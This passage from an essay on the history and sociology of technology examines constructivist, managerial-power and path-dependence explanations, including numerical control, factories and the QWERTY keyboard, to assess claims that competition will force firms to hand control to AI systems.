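Pinch and Bijker's critics mostly accepted that groups shape technology but complained that the theory did little to explain why one group prevails. Stewart Russell replied to the paper in the same journal in 1986. According to Klein and Kleinman, one of his points was that a "group" may be a diverse collection of subgroups for whom somebody claims to speak. A company that announces what "users" want from its coding system may be speaking for the managers who buy it, not the programmers who work with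 it or the people whose wages it calculates.

Pinch and Bijker partly anticipated this. They tell researchers to check whether a group shares one set of meanings and to split it if not, which is why they treat women cyclists separately from cyclists in general. That deals with careless grouping, but not with differences in power between the resulting groups.

Klein and Kleinman take the criticism about power much further, arguing that the theory implicitly treats groups as equals who are all present while the design takes shape and who typically reach consensus. They also criticise the method for finding the groups, which Bijker compared to rolling a snowball. The researcher asks a few participants which groups matter, then asks those groups, and continues until no new names come up. Participants may never mention a group that was excluded from the process altogether. The definition in *The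 Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* raises a similar problem, because it treats a group as relevant when the group explicitly attributes a meaning to the device. Workers who don't know that an AI system calculates their pay would not count as relevant under this definition, even though its mistakes affect them.

Their other complaint is that Bijker repeatedly reports that a group or a device succeeded, and that closure came through consensus, without explaining what produced the success or the consensus. He remarks, for example, that the Edison company's patents gave it a relatively strong position in lighting, but never asks why a patent strengthens its owner. The bicycle tyre shows why this matters. Dunlop lost his patent because somebody had applied a similar idea to carriages forty years earlier. To save his business, he bought later patents, most importantly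 Charles Welch's for a tyre that riders could easily detach. Patent law and the money to buy patents helped determine who could sell air tyres, regardless of what cyclists thought the tyres were for.

Klein and Kleinman would start instead from structures, meaning the formal and informal rules that give some people more resources and freedom to act than others. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, likewise doubted that the original theory could deal with conflict between groups. He linked the continual redesign of mountain bikes to a wider economic change, the flexible production systems that appeared in the mid-1970s.

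The constructivists made some concessions. Bijker's 1995 account of the bicycle covers manufacturers, Parliament, advertising and gender mores, whereas the 1984 version relied mainly on the contrasting visions of two groups of potential buyers. He also added the "technological frame", a group's shared stock of goals, theories, rules of thumb and tests, which makes some designs easy for its members to think of and others hard. Pinch and Ronald Kline studied how gender roles influenced what rural Americans did with cars. Men adapted them as mobile power sources, while the traditional view of men as the technical experts kept women out of the redesign. Bijker generally defended his concepts as ways to help a researcher notice things, not as a procedure to follow mechanically. Klein and Kleinman reply that other concepts might then do as well or better, and they seem to be right.

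This criticism complicates the argument about AI. If the most powerful groups set the standard for what works, and markets give power to whoever makes the most profit, then competition may be choosing the standard, which would make it less open to change than constructivists often imply. In the payroll company, the product manager's count of changes might become the standard only because the product manager controls the budget. Still, a standard that rests on a budget, a patent or a contract is easier to change than one that rests on the mechanics of a wheel, if someone with enough power wants to change it.

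### What happens after closure

The political theorist Langdon Winner made a different attack in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He objected that social constructivists explain how technologies arise but say nothing about what those technologies then do to people. He also thought that they overlook both the people who have no voice in the process and the options that were never considered. He argued that because they decline to judge between rival interpretations, their work is of little use in debates about the place of technology in human life.

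The complaint about consequences applies directly to handing control to AI. A study of the payroll company in the style of Pinch and Bijker would show how its managers, engineers and customers came to agree that the AI system works, and it could end there. The danger that Hendrycks and Kulveit describe begins later, when the engineers who understood the old code have retired and nobody can tell whether the system still does what the groups agreed it should.

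Constructivists can reply that Bijker wanted to study how technology and society change together, and that this subject includes consequences. They can add that closure isn't final. In the 1890s people regarded the motor car as a clean alternative to the horse, but by the 1960s new groups held the opposite view. The farmers Kline and Pinch studied also found new uses for the car after its makers had settled the design.

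These replies are fair for cars. Anybody could see the smoke, and governments could tighten the rules year by year without knowing how to build an engine. Delegating control can be different, because reopening the question of whether the payroll system works requires somebody who can examine its decisions and reverse them. A company that has given up both abilities has made closure about the system much harder to undo. A constructivist history of bicycles gives no reason to expect this, because using a bicycle does not take away the rider's ability to judge it.

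### Which pressure does the selecting?

Pinch and Bijker describe the development of a technology as "an alternation of variation and selection". To explain why some variants survive and others die, they look at the problems that each design solved for each social group. As Dafoe has pointed out, they too have a theory of selection. They differ from him over whether the dominant pressure is the approval of social groups or the need to win.

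The bicycle is an odd example for anyone who wants to play down the need to win, because people raced bicycles. The sport's governing body in Britain held its first amateur championships in 1878 and its first for safety bicycles in 1889. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy won all the safety titles on air tyres. A determinist could argue that critics called the air tyre ugly and slippery, but their criticism stopped mattering once the tyre won races. On this account, the tyre succeeded because it was faster, and the redefinition that Pinch and Bijker emphasise was people accepting that fact.

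Mecredy's victories are less conclusive than they seem. Another rider, Osmond, won all the high-wheeler championships in the same year, so a rider could sweep the titles without a new kind of tyre. Still, there is no good reason to doubt that air tyres were faster, and the competitive argument is basically sound for racers. A racer who kept solid tyres while his rivals changed to air could expect to lose, whatever he thought of how air tyres looked.

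Racing was an efficient way to find the fastest bicycle, but only after some people had agreed to look for speed. The organisers defined the contest. They set the distances and gave high-wheelers, tricycles and safeties separate championships, so in those events a safety didn't have to beat a high-wheeler. A prize for the smoothest ride over cobbles, or for the fewest falls in a wet month, would have tested different things and might have favoured spring frames.

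Racing also put no direct pressure on most cyclists. A woman riding to church lost nothing if somebody passed her. Manufacturers were under more pressure, since a firm whose bicycles looked slow might lose customers to one whose bicycles won, but only if buyers cared about racing results. Buyers evidently did care, perhaps because they could read race results in a newspaper but had to ride a bicycle to judge its comfort. An AI developer whose customers choose by published test scores is in a similar position to those manufacturers.

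The example therefore supports each side for a different period. Early on, groups with different purposes settled what a bicycle was for and which machines would race against each other, and nothing in the machines forced their decision. Later, those who had entered the races had little choice about tyres. Military rivalry fits the early period less well, because a state can't avoid an attack by declining to compete. Lending and software are closer to the bicycle trade, although a lender or software company that may not want to compete can be made to do so when customers and investors compare it with rivals on speed or price.

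## The view that owners and managers choose technologies that serve their power

People who control budgets, like the product manager in the payroll company, may prefer one machine over another because it strengthens their position against the people who work with it. They seldom have to admit this. They have to justify new equipment as a saving, and a board is unlikely to argue with a manager who says that competitors already have it.

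Langdon Winner retells a clear example in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", an essay in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980). In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in the foundry of his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled men could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more than before. McCormick gave the machines up after three years, by which time they had helped him destroy the union his skilled moulders had organised.

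An observer who saw only the purchase would have called it modernisation. Still, McCormick dropped the machines once the union was gone, as a competitive determinist would expect of equipment that raises costs. When a machine suits the managers and stays in use, it is harder to tell whether they kept it because it serves their power or because it lowers costs.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

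In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble (1979) asked why American industry automated its machine tools in one way when at least two were available. A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal from a workpiece until it has the right shape. A machinist traditionally steered it with cranks and levers and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. After the Second World War, engineers knew roughly how to control the machine with a tape, but getting the instructions onto the tape was harder.

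One answer was record-playback, which General Electric (GE), the Gisholt company and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape produced copies of the part. Every new part needed a new recording, so the firm still needed a machinist who could make the part.

The other answer was numerical control. A programmer in an office uses the engineering drawing to describe the part mathematically, works out the path of the cutting tool, and breaks that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold this idea to the US Air Force in 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did most of the research and demonstrated a working numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

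Numerical control became the standard, and record-playback all but disappeared from machine shops.

### Who paid

Private firms were slow to take an interest in numerical control. *Forces of Production* (Noble 2011, first published in 1984) quotes the designer of a later system, who recalled that MIT's work between 1952 and 1955 had not persuaded a single aerospace company to risk its own money on numerical control. In 1955 the Air Force changed the specifications on $100 million worth of machine orders from tracer control, in which the tool follows a physical pattern, to numerical control. It also agreed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the new machines in its contractors' factories and to pay the contractors to learn to use them. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million developing and spreading the technology.

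Many of the aircraft companies worked on cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers a firm's costs and adds a profit, so they had little reason to look for a cheaper system. The Air Force also pushed for a single programming language, APT, which needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Companies that wanted military work had to adopt it. According to Noble, this held back simpler languages for a decade and shut smaller firms out of government jobs.

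An aircraft manufacturer in 1956 could therefore have said truthfully that it had no choice about numerical control, because its customer, the Air Force, specified it. But the Air Force had been advised to consider another method. Thomas Edwards, an Air Force specialist who monitored the MIT project, argued in 1951 that recording a machine's movements would be much cheaper for many jobs because it needed no high-speed computer. A colleague recalled that Edwards's superiors thought they had already invested too much in numerical control.

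### What managers said they wanted

Noble also argues that managers disliked record-playback because it left machinists in charge. GE began its project in 1946, the year it lost a long strike at its Schenectady plant. Machinists led the union there, and the engineers did not tell the union about the project. A visitor to one of the demonstrations reportedly asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". Earl Troup, who worked on applications at GE, explained that with record-playback the machinist still decided the machine's speed, the number of cuts and the output. He said numerical control moved those decisions to management, and he saw no reason why management shouldn't have them.

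Managers elsewhere were just as frank. Bethlehem Steel complained to GE that the men who ground its steel rolls decided for themselves how many to finish in a day, and GE designed an automatic grinder to stop this. Two managers at a Connecticut plant first told Noble that operators couldn't learn to write programs. When he pointed out that their operators already read the coded tapes to catch mistakes, the managers admitted that they didn't want operators to write programs.

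These remarks show that managers valued control, but not how much it mattered compared with their other reasons. Noble gathered many of them decades after the events, and according to the book's later preface, he wrote it as a contribution to the labour movement. The Society for the History of Technology describes the book's reception as "distinctly polarized". Noble's witnesses also mention other obstacles to record-playback. GE's prototype had about 200 electronic tubes, which alarmed people who ran machine shops, and it copied any error in the pattern used to make the recording. GE also sold its controls only to machine-tool builders, so the small workshops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it.

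The evidence about money is firmer because it comes from budgets and purchase orders, which don't depend on anyone's memory. The spending they record would explain much of the outcome even if no manager had distrusted machinists.

The best evidence that managers choose technologies for control comes from a case where a cheaper alternative was already in use. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's tool and die shop at Dearborn, spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simple way to write programs for straight cuts. The machinists prepared tapes for three typical parts at a fifth of the programming office's cost and in a quarter of the time. The shop used Kuhn's method for all such work for a year and a half. When the union claimed programming as its members' job, Ford refused to concede this and ordered Kuhn to return to the office system.

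The trial covered only three parts, and the account is Kuhn's own. But if it is roughly right, Ford knew of an arrangement that cost less and kept skilled people in charge, and gave it up to avoid strengthening the union. Ford could afford this because programming was a small part of the cost of a car, and because it had few domestic rivals that might have gained by choosing differently.

### Wing panels and ordinary parts

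The main counter-argument is that numerical control could do things record-playback could not. New combat aircraft needed wing panels and engine blades with complicated curves, cut from metals that were hard to machine. Some of the machines had to move along five axes at once, typically three directions of travel and two of tilt. No machinist can steer five axes by hand, so there would have been nothing to record. Noble concedes this, and also accepts that numerical control was expected to bring larger savings on the patterns and clamps that shops had to make and store for each part.

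The concession explains why the Air Force wanted numerical control for its wings, but not why a shop making brackets should have had no alternative. David Gossard, an engineer who later built a system that machinists could program by simulating cuts on a screen, estimated that 80 percent of uses outside aerospace needed two and a half axes or fewer. A half axis is a depth the program can set but not vary during a cut. The two methods could in principle have competed in most of the trade, but they never did so on equal terms because only numerical control had $62 million in funding.

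Military rivalry did lead to the choice of numerical control for aircraft, because a country that wanted the fastest planes needed some way to cut their wings. Subsidies and standards then spread numerical control to ordinary metalwork, with little test of whether it was the cheaper option there.

The later spread of numerical control to small firms counts against the stronger versions of Noble's argument. In The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a company supplying computer systems to toolmakers, objected that about 90 percent of the machines were in small workshops. The owner of a ten-person shop has no programming department to protect. Kuttner had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in control, and he thought it raised the machinist's skill. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants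 with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled machines. That refutes Kuttner's figure, but those plants also had 60 percent of all machine tools, so by then their share of numerically controlled machines was only proportional. As prices fell, people bought numerical control for reasons unrelated to disciplining workers.

Managers could also overcome their distrust of recorded skill when the technical case for it was strong enough. The first industrial robots, which Unimation built from 1958 and sold to General Motors in 1961, were programmed by record-playback. A worker guided the arm through a weld and the machine repeated it. Unimation's founder said that managers often feared workers would program the robots to go slowly. Managers bought the robots anyway because nobody had an affordable way to describe such movements numerically.

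### What happened on the shop floor

If numerical control was meant to take control away from machinists, it largely failed. Managers had expected to base pay and output targets on how long a tape took to run. But drills wandered, cutters wore down and castings sprang back when the clamps came off, so an operator had to keep correcting the machine. Firms that had put unskilled people on the new equipment soon reversed the decision, because an inexperienced operator could wreck an expensive machine.

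Operators also continued to set the pace. Noble found shops where every speed dial was set to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming machines at 130 percent of the speed they wanted, so that an operator who turned the dial down to 70 percent would still run at 91 percent of the intended speed. Others locked the dials and then had trouble producing good parts.

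The programs now came from the office, but the machinists kept the ability to notice and correct problems because the machines were unreliable. If the tapes had worked as advertised, the managers' plan might have succeeded, so the failure of deskilling in the 1960s and 1970s is poor evidence about what would happen with a more dependable technology.

### The same machines under different rules

By the late 1970s, manufacturers were building small computers into machine tools, which made it possible to change a program at the machine. Noble compared two plants that used this technology, known as computer numerical control: a GE factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. The plants had similar numbers of workers, made similar aircraft parts and turbines, and used the same types of machine.

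At Lynn only supervisors and programmers could edit a program, and the controls were often locked. If a program failed on the night shift, the machine might stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg the operators routinely edited programs themselves, changing the order of operations or sometimes the whole structure. When they were satisfied they produced a corrected tape, which a programmer approved before it went into the library. One programmer said he didn't mind, because the operator knew best how to get good results from his own machine.

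The comparison shows that the machines did not determine who could change a program, but not that the two arrangements performed equally well. Noble describes idle machines and poorer quality at Lynn but gives no matched figures for cost or output, and Kongsberg, as a state-owned arms factory, may have been sheltered from competition. He also calls Kongsberg unusual even for Norway. Its union was exceptionally strong, had hired its own computer researchers, and had a "data shop steward" to examine every new system before it arrived.

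A comparison of ordinary firms in two market economies avoids some of these problems. Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues (1982), in *New Technology and Craftsmen's Skills in Great Britain and West Germany*, suggested that the consequences of computer numerical control could vary with a country's traditions. In the plants they studied, British firms tended to give programming to a separate planning office, whereas West German firms more often left much of it to skilled workers and foremen on the shop floor. West Germany had a large apprenticeship system, so its managers could count on finding operators able to do the work.

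Sorge and colleagues argued that attributing the effects of microelectronics to either technical imperatives or capitalism overlooks national differences. The criticism about capitalism applies to Noble, since both countries were capitalist. Giving skilled workers a large part in programming also evidently didn't ruin West German firms, as the country was one of the world's leading exporters of machine tools at the time, though its firms might have prospered for other reasons.

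### Did the factory win through control or efficiency?

Economists and historians have had the same argument about the factory. Before factories, many English merchants delivered wool or yarn to families who spun or wove it at home, at their own pace. In "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that the factory replaced this system because it let owners supervise workers, not because it was technologically better. Under supervision, workers put in longer and steadier hours and had fewer chances to keep some of the material. He made a similar point about the division of labour in Adam Smith's pin factory. If the gain comes from not switching between tasks, one family could save the same time by drawing wire for a day or two, then cutting it for a day or two. In Marglin's view, giving each worker a single task for life made the employer indispensable as the only person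 who could combine the workers' output into a finished product.

The historian David Landes replied in "What Do Bosses Really Do?" (1986) that dividing the work saved money because an employer could pay skilled wages for only the tasks that needed skill. Owners had long wanted more control over their workers, but workshops that merely gathered workers under one roof usually had trouble competing with cottage production, which cost merchants very little. Factories spread when powered machinery made them cheaper than cottage production.

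Landes has the better explanation of the timing, at least in textiles, where a water wheel or steam engine could drive many machines in one building but not in scattered cottages. But Marglin is right that a lower cost to the owner need not mean a better technique. Suppose a weaver produces one yard of cloth an hour and earns 120 pence a week. At home she works 50 hours, and each yard costs the merchant 2.4 pence in wages. In a factory she works 70 hours for the same pay, and each yard costs about 1.7 pence. The factory owner can undercut the merchant even though she weaves no more cloth per hour.

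In principle, an analyst can distinguish efficiency from control by asking whether output rises for the same hours and effort. But competition favors firms with lower costs, whether those come from a steam engine or from longer hours. Noble similarly notes that a machine that raises output directly and one that does so by weakening workers' resistance look alike on a balance sheet.

This limits Marglin's argument against competitive determinism. Even if he is right about why factories began, a merchant who kept using cottages would still have lost orders to factories. His argument matters more for the no-agreement premise. A law that limited the working week to 50 hours would have removed the factory's whole advantage in the example, but not an advantage from steam power.

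### Technologies that require authority and technologies that suit it

A defender of the factory can say that some kinds of work need a boss. Winner's Daedalus essay distinguishes two versions of this claim. The stronger is that a technology can't operate without a certain form of authority. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need strict discipline even after a workers' revolution. The weaker is that a technology is strongly compatible with a form of authority but doesn't require it. Many advocates of solar power, for example, thought it suited local democratic control but didn't suppose that it could work only in a democracy.

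Winner thought the atom bomb met the stricter test, since nobody can safely leave its use to an unpredictable group. He was less sure about large industrial systems. The business historian Alfred Chandler had shown that hierarchies of salaried managers ran nineteenth-century railways. Winner accepted the pattern but asked whether running trains required it or the people in charge had imposed it. He also noticed that claims of necessity easily end an argument, as when anyone who proposes giving workers a say is told that this is "no way to run a railroad".

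By Winner's test, numerical control suited office control but, as Kongsberg shows, didn't require it. People who claim that AI will force delegation usually have to show that AI requires it. That means showing that a system which approves loans or releases software can't work competitively while staff keep the power to reverse its decisions. Evidence that such systems make it convenient to dismiss the staff shows only that AI suits delegation.

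Winner's account of the tomato harvester shows that a technology can leave people little choice even when it is only compatible with a particular distribution of power and does not require it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cost more than $50,000 and cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton. At a saving of six dollars a ton, a grower had to harvest over 8,300 tons to recover the price. That would take ten months for a grower producing 10,000 tons a year and nearly 17 years for one producing 500. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. Scholars who studied the case found no plot against small farms. Large growers liked the machine and it also lowered their costs, so small growers gained nothing by pointing out whom it favoured. There had been more room for choice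 earlier, when a public university decided what kind of machine to work on.

### How rational choices can favour one side

In *Critical Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg tries to explain why such choices so often favour owners and managers. He accepts that engineers generally decide rationally, by evidence and efficiency. But he thinks that several designs are usually workable, and that engineers in disciplines that grew up serving management have learned to count some drawbacks and ignore others. An engineer can then choose correctly by the discipline's standards and still favour the owners without intending to.

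He says managers protect their "operational autonomy", the freedom to run an organisation without answering to the people affected. They use that freedom to choose technology that tends to preserve it. On this account, Ford's decision about programming was consistent with protecting managers' autonomy, even if it cost money.

The Soviet Union is a difficulty for Feenberg, because it abolished private owners but ended up with factories and bosses like those in the West. He answers that Soviet planners copied Western machines and methods and imported the hierarchy along with them. This is plausible, but a competitive determinist could reply that the planners copied because they needed to match the industrial and military strength of their rivals.

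Feenberg agrees with Marx that markets compel capitalists to act in certain ways or "disappear from the scene", whatever their personal motives. He is therefore closer to the competitive argument than his title suggests, but he disagrees about what the market compels. If three designs would all keep a firm in business, competition cannot explain why managers picked the one that gave them the most authority.

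### Choosing the direction of automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that innovators can aim to replace workers or to make them more useful, and that the balance depends on who has power and what those people believe progress to be. They also argue that some automation displaces workers while barely raising productivity. Self-service checkouts are an example, because the customer does much of the cashier's work.

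They also blame taxes that favour equipment over labour. Suppose a firm pays 100 dollars for a task done by a person, of which 25 is tax, and could have a lightly taxed machine do it for 90. Automating saves the firm 10 dollars, but it uses 90 dollars' worth of resources to replace labour worth 75 dollars before tax. A rival that kept its staff would be at a real disadvantage, but the legislature created that disadvantage and could remove it.

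Economists who doubt the thesis reply that nobody can reliably tell in advance which inventions will replace workers and which will help them. Spreadsheets took over arithmetic that clerks used to do, but also made it worth employing more people to analyse the results. A government that tried to steer research might therefore steer it badly. These economists add that counting the jobs lost at an automating firm misses those that appear elsewhere when its prices fall. Both replies are good reasons for modesty about policy, but they don't show that the present direction is the only profitable one.

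Firms can also refuse automation that brings only a small gain. A supermarket that keeps its cashiers may earn slightly less, or may attract customers who dislike scanning their own shopping. If its managers installed self-checkout for such a small gain, they couldn't justify it by saying the supermarket needed it to survive.

### When a missing alternative counts as evidence

It can be misleading to defend the no-alternative premise by pointing out that firms are not buying arrangements that keep people in control. A visitor to Ford's shop in the early 1970s, for example, would have found no machinists writing programs, and could have concluded from that alone that the office wrote them better.

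We would learn more from knowing whether anyone had tried both arrangements on the same work, and whether the people who chose between them would have lost authority under one. It also helps to look at rivals who don't share their preference. According to Noble, by 1972 about 90 percent of Japanese numerically controlled machines used a simpler and cheaper kind of motor control that American manufacturers had neglected, following the precedent set by the Air Force and MIT. Competition from rivals with different interests can work against a design that the powerful prefer.

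This objection is strong when several designs perform about equally well, because competition then leaves the choice open and those with power can make it. For most metal parts, programming at the machine and programming in the office seem to have worked about equally well. The objection is weak when the design the powerful party prefers also outcompetes the others, as with the harvester and the five-axis wing panel. Showing that the harvester served growers' interests doesn't change the fact that picking by hand cost more.

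Noble's history also differs from the AI case in who gains control. Numerical control was meant to move decisions from machinists to managers, so people still made them. Delegating control to AI would take decisions away from managers as well. The motive Noble describes should make executives keen on a lending system that replaces loan officers, but wary of one whose decisions they can't reverse. A bank's directors could still end up with the second system by adopting the first. The machinists at Lynn were still there to notice when a program was wrong, whereas directors who had dismissed every loan officer might keep the authority to overrule the system but have nobody left who could tell them when they should.

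## The view that early accidents, not merit, settle which technology wins

The managers at Ford and General Electric knew which way of programming they wanted. But a technology can also win without anyone planning it, if each new user makes it a little more attractive to the next. A few early choices, made for reasons that soon stop mattering, can then determine what everybody uses decades later. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. It can lead to lock-in, where switching to another technology is too costly for anyone to do alone.

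The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its best-known mathematical form. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where all the cars arrive at about the same time. The drivers don't care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a few drivers swerved to avoid a dog, everyone joins it. It would be wrong to explain the outcome by the merits of the winning side.

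### A queue of buyers

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in an unpredictable order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Economists usually cite the version in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Suppose that half of the buyers lean towards A, which they value at 10 against 8 for B, and the other half lean towards B by the same margin. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value, because suppliers have improved it or more people know how to use it. If *a* people have bought A and *b* have bought B, a buyer who leans towards B will nevertheless prefer A when

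8 + 0.5*a* > 10 + 0.5*b*, which gives *a* − *b* > 4.

While neither technology leads by more than four purchases, all buyers follow their own taste, and the lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Once A leads by five, even buyers who lean towards B choose A, so the lead keeps growing and B never sells again. B is equally likely to shut out A, and one of them reaches a lead of five after 25 purchases on average. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which.

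Nobody loses much in this version, because A and B are equally good. Now let each adopter of B add 0.6 instead of 0.5. With 100 earlier adopters, the technologies would be worth:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| To a buyer who leans towards A | 60 | 68 |
| To a buyer who leans towards B | 58 | 70 |

At that scale, B is better for everyone. But suppose the first five buyers all happen to lean towards A. The sixth leans towards B, but would get 10.5 from A and 10 from B, so buys A, as does everyone afterwards. The chance of such a run is only 1 in 32, but A can also build its lead more slowly. If buyers arrive in random order, A ends up with the whole market roughly a third of the time.

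In the model, the cost of changing course also rises quickly. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would have persuaded the sixth buyer to choose B. After 100 people have bought A, a buyer who leans towards B values A at 58 and B at still only 10, so the subsidy would have to exceed 48. Arthur concluded that the timing of policy is crucial when popularity improves a technology, and matters little otherwise.

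Popularity doesn't improve every technology. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. The benefit of joining the majority may also level off. If it stopped growing after the third adopter, neither technology could gain more than 1.5 points from its popularity, less than the 2 points by which each buyer prefers one to the other, so both would survive. Anyone who claims that early accidents will lock in a way of using AI therefore has to show that the benefit of joining the majority keeps growing until it outweighs users' differing preferences.

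### The typewriter keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout, named after the first six letters of its top row. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. The metal arms of his typewriter jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. The gun maker Remington acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

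At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival makers soon brought out designs that avoided jamming, so they were free to arrange the keys differently. The "Ideal" layout, for example, had a row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly converging on QWERTY.

David's explanation centres on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on Remington's layout. A typewriter was useful only to an office that could hire someone who knew its keyboard. As more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more typists reason to learn the layout. A small lead could grow because people wanted the layout they expected others to choose. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could change their keyboards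 cheaply, so they adopted the layout typists already knew.

David went further and said that competition had standardised the industry "on the wrong system". He cited wartime US Navy experiments with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. They appeared to show that typists who switched to it gained enough speed to pay for their retraining within ten days.

### The case against the Navy trial

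Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a shorter version of their case published in *Reason*, they describe searching several national libraries for the Navy report before finding a copy held by a group of Dvorak enthusiasts.

The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists, who had extra training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and gained 28 percent. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four. Averaging raised the QWERTY group's recorded starting speed and lowered its recorded final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the higher starting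 speed alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak stood to profit from his patent and was also the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the 1944 experiment himself.

Strong ran his own trial for the US General Services Administration in the mid-1950s. Ten government typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed. When they trained further, they improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who practised on QWERTY.

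The trial had only ten typists in each group, and a trial of retraining can't settle which layout a beginner should learn. The long retraining fits the idea of lock-in quite well, because a locked-in typist is someone who would lose by switching. But the trial doesn't support David's claim that QWERTY was a costly mistake. Other layouts also had fast typists. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different keyboard. Today anyone can change a computer's keyboard layout in its settings, but few people do.

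QWERTY can be a historical accident even if it is a good keyboard layout. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and simple electronic search experiments to test claims about the layout's origins. He found strong support for the view that its development was path dependent and that specific historical circumstances played a large part.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

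Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which they think other writers often confuse:

- *First-degree.* An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when an island's drivers all end up on the left.
- *Second-degree.* The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- *Third-degree.* People knew of a better option, or could have known, and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it.

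Only third-degree path dependence involves an error that somebody could have remedied. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because anyone who can see a better path has a reason to pay others to take it. Suppose a company owns technology B in the second version of the model, and the first buyers all lean towards A. The company can win the first buyer with a discount of just over 2, and the next three with discounts of just over 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2. Everyone from the fifth buyer on chooses B without a discount. The company has locked in the better technology for a total of about 4.4, and it can recover the money from later buyers, who get far more out of B than they would have from A.

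Their example is home video. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS went on sale there in 1977. VHS could record for longer at a similar picture quality, and its owners recruited other manufacturers to build it. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Betamax's early lead evidently did not protect it once buyers saw a difference they cared about.

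This remedy needs an owner who can collect the later gains. Nobody owns the practice of having a loan officer read an applicant's file, so nobody can subsidise the first banks that keep it and charge the rest. A company that sells software for reviewing AI decisions might partly fill that role, but it would have to compete with companies selling systems that need no review.

Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This is somewhat reassuring about simple choices between products, but an experiment with volunteers can't reproduce a profession whose members have retired without training successors.

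### David's reply

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) accused his critics of circular reasoning. They say that a serious error would be profitable to correct, and infer that an error nobody has corrected can't be serious. But what pays one firm, given what others already use, can differ from what would be best for everyone. The hundred-and-first buyer in the model is right to take A at 58 over B at 10, even though all the buyers together would have done better with B.

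He also thought the critics had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Once somebody has shown that adoption of a technology makes further adoption more likely, economic theory no longer gives any reason to presume that the best option won, so those who say it did should have to show it. Path dependence could matter even without any loss of efficiency, since it might affect who gains. A comparison of keyboards today would also leave out any harm the choice had done to typists on older machines.

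David is right about the logic, but he does not defend the Navy trial. It is fairest to put the burden of proof on anyone who makes a claim about merit. Someone who says unreviewed AI lending will win because it is better needs evidence, and so does someone who says supervised lending would have been just as good with equal investment.

Evidence for the second kind of claim is hard to find. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have been preferable to petrol cars if engineers had developed them as thoroughly. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote that a similar claim about electric cars is impossible to refute, because no one can know what engineers would have learned from research they didn't do. Since then, decades of battery development, much of it for phones and laptops, have made electric cars competitive in many markets. This shows that a technology can look inferior for a long time partly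 because people have not worked on it, though it doesn't prove that motorists chose wrongly in 1900.

### The reactor that came from a submarine

David thought light-water reactors were a better example than keyboards. A reactor needs a coolant to carry away its heat, and most designs also need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Their competitors included gas-cooled reactors and reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

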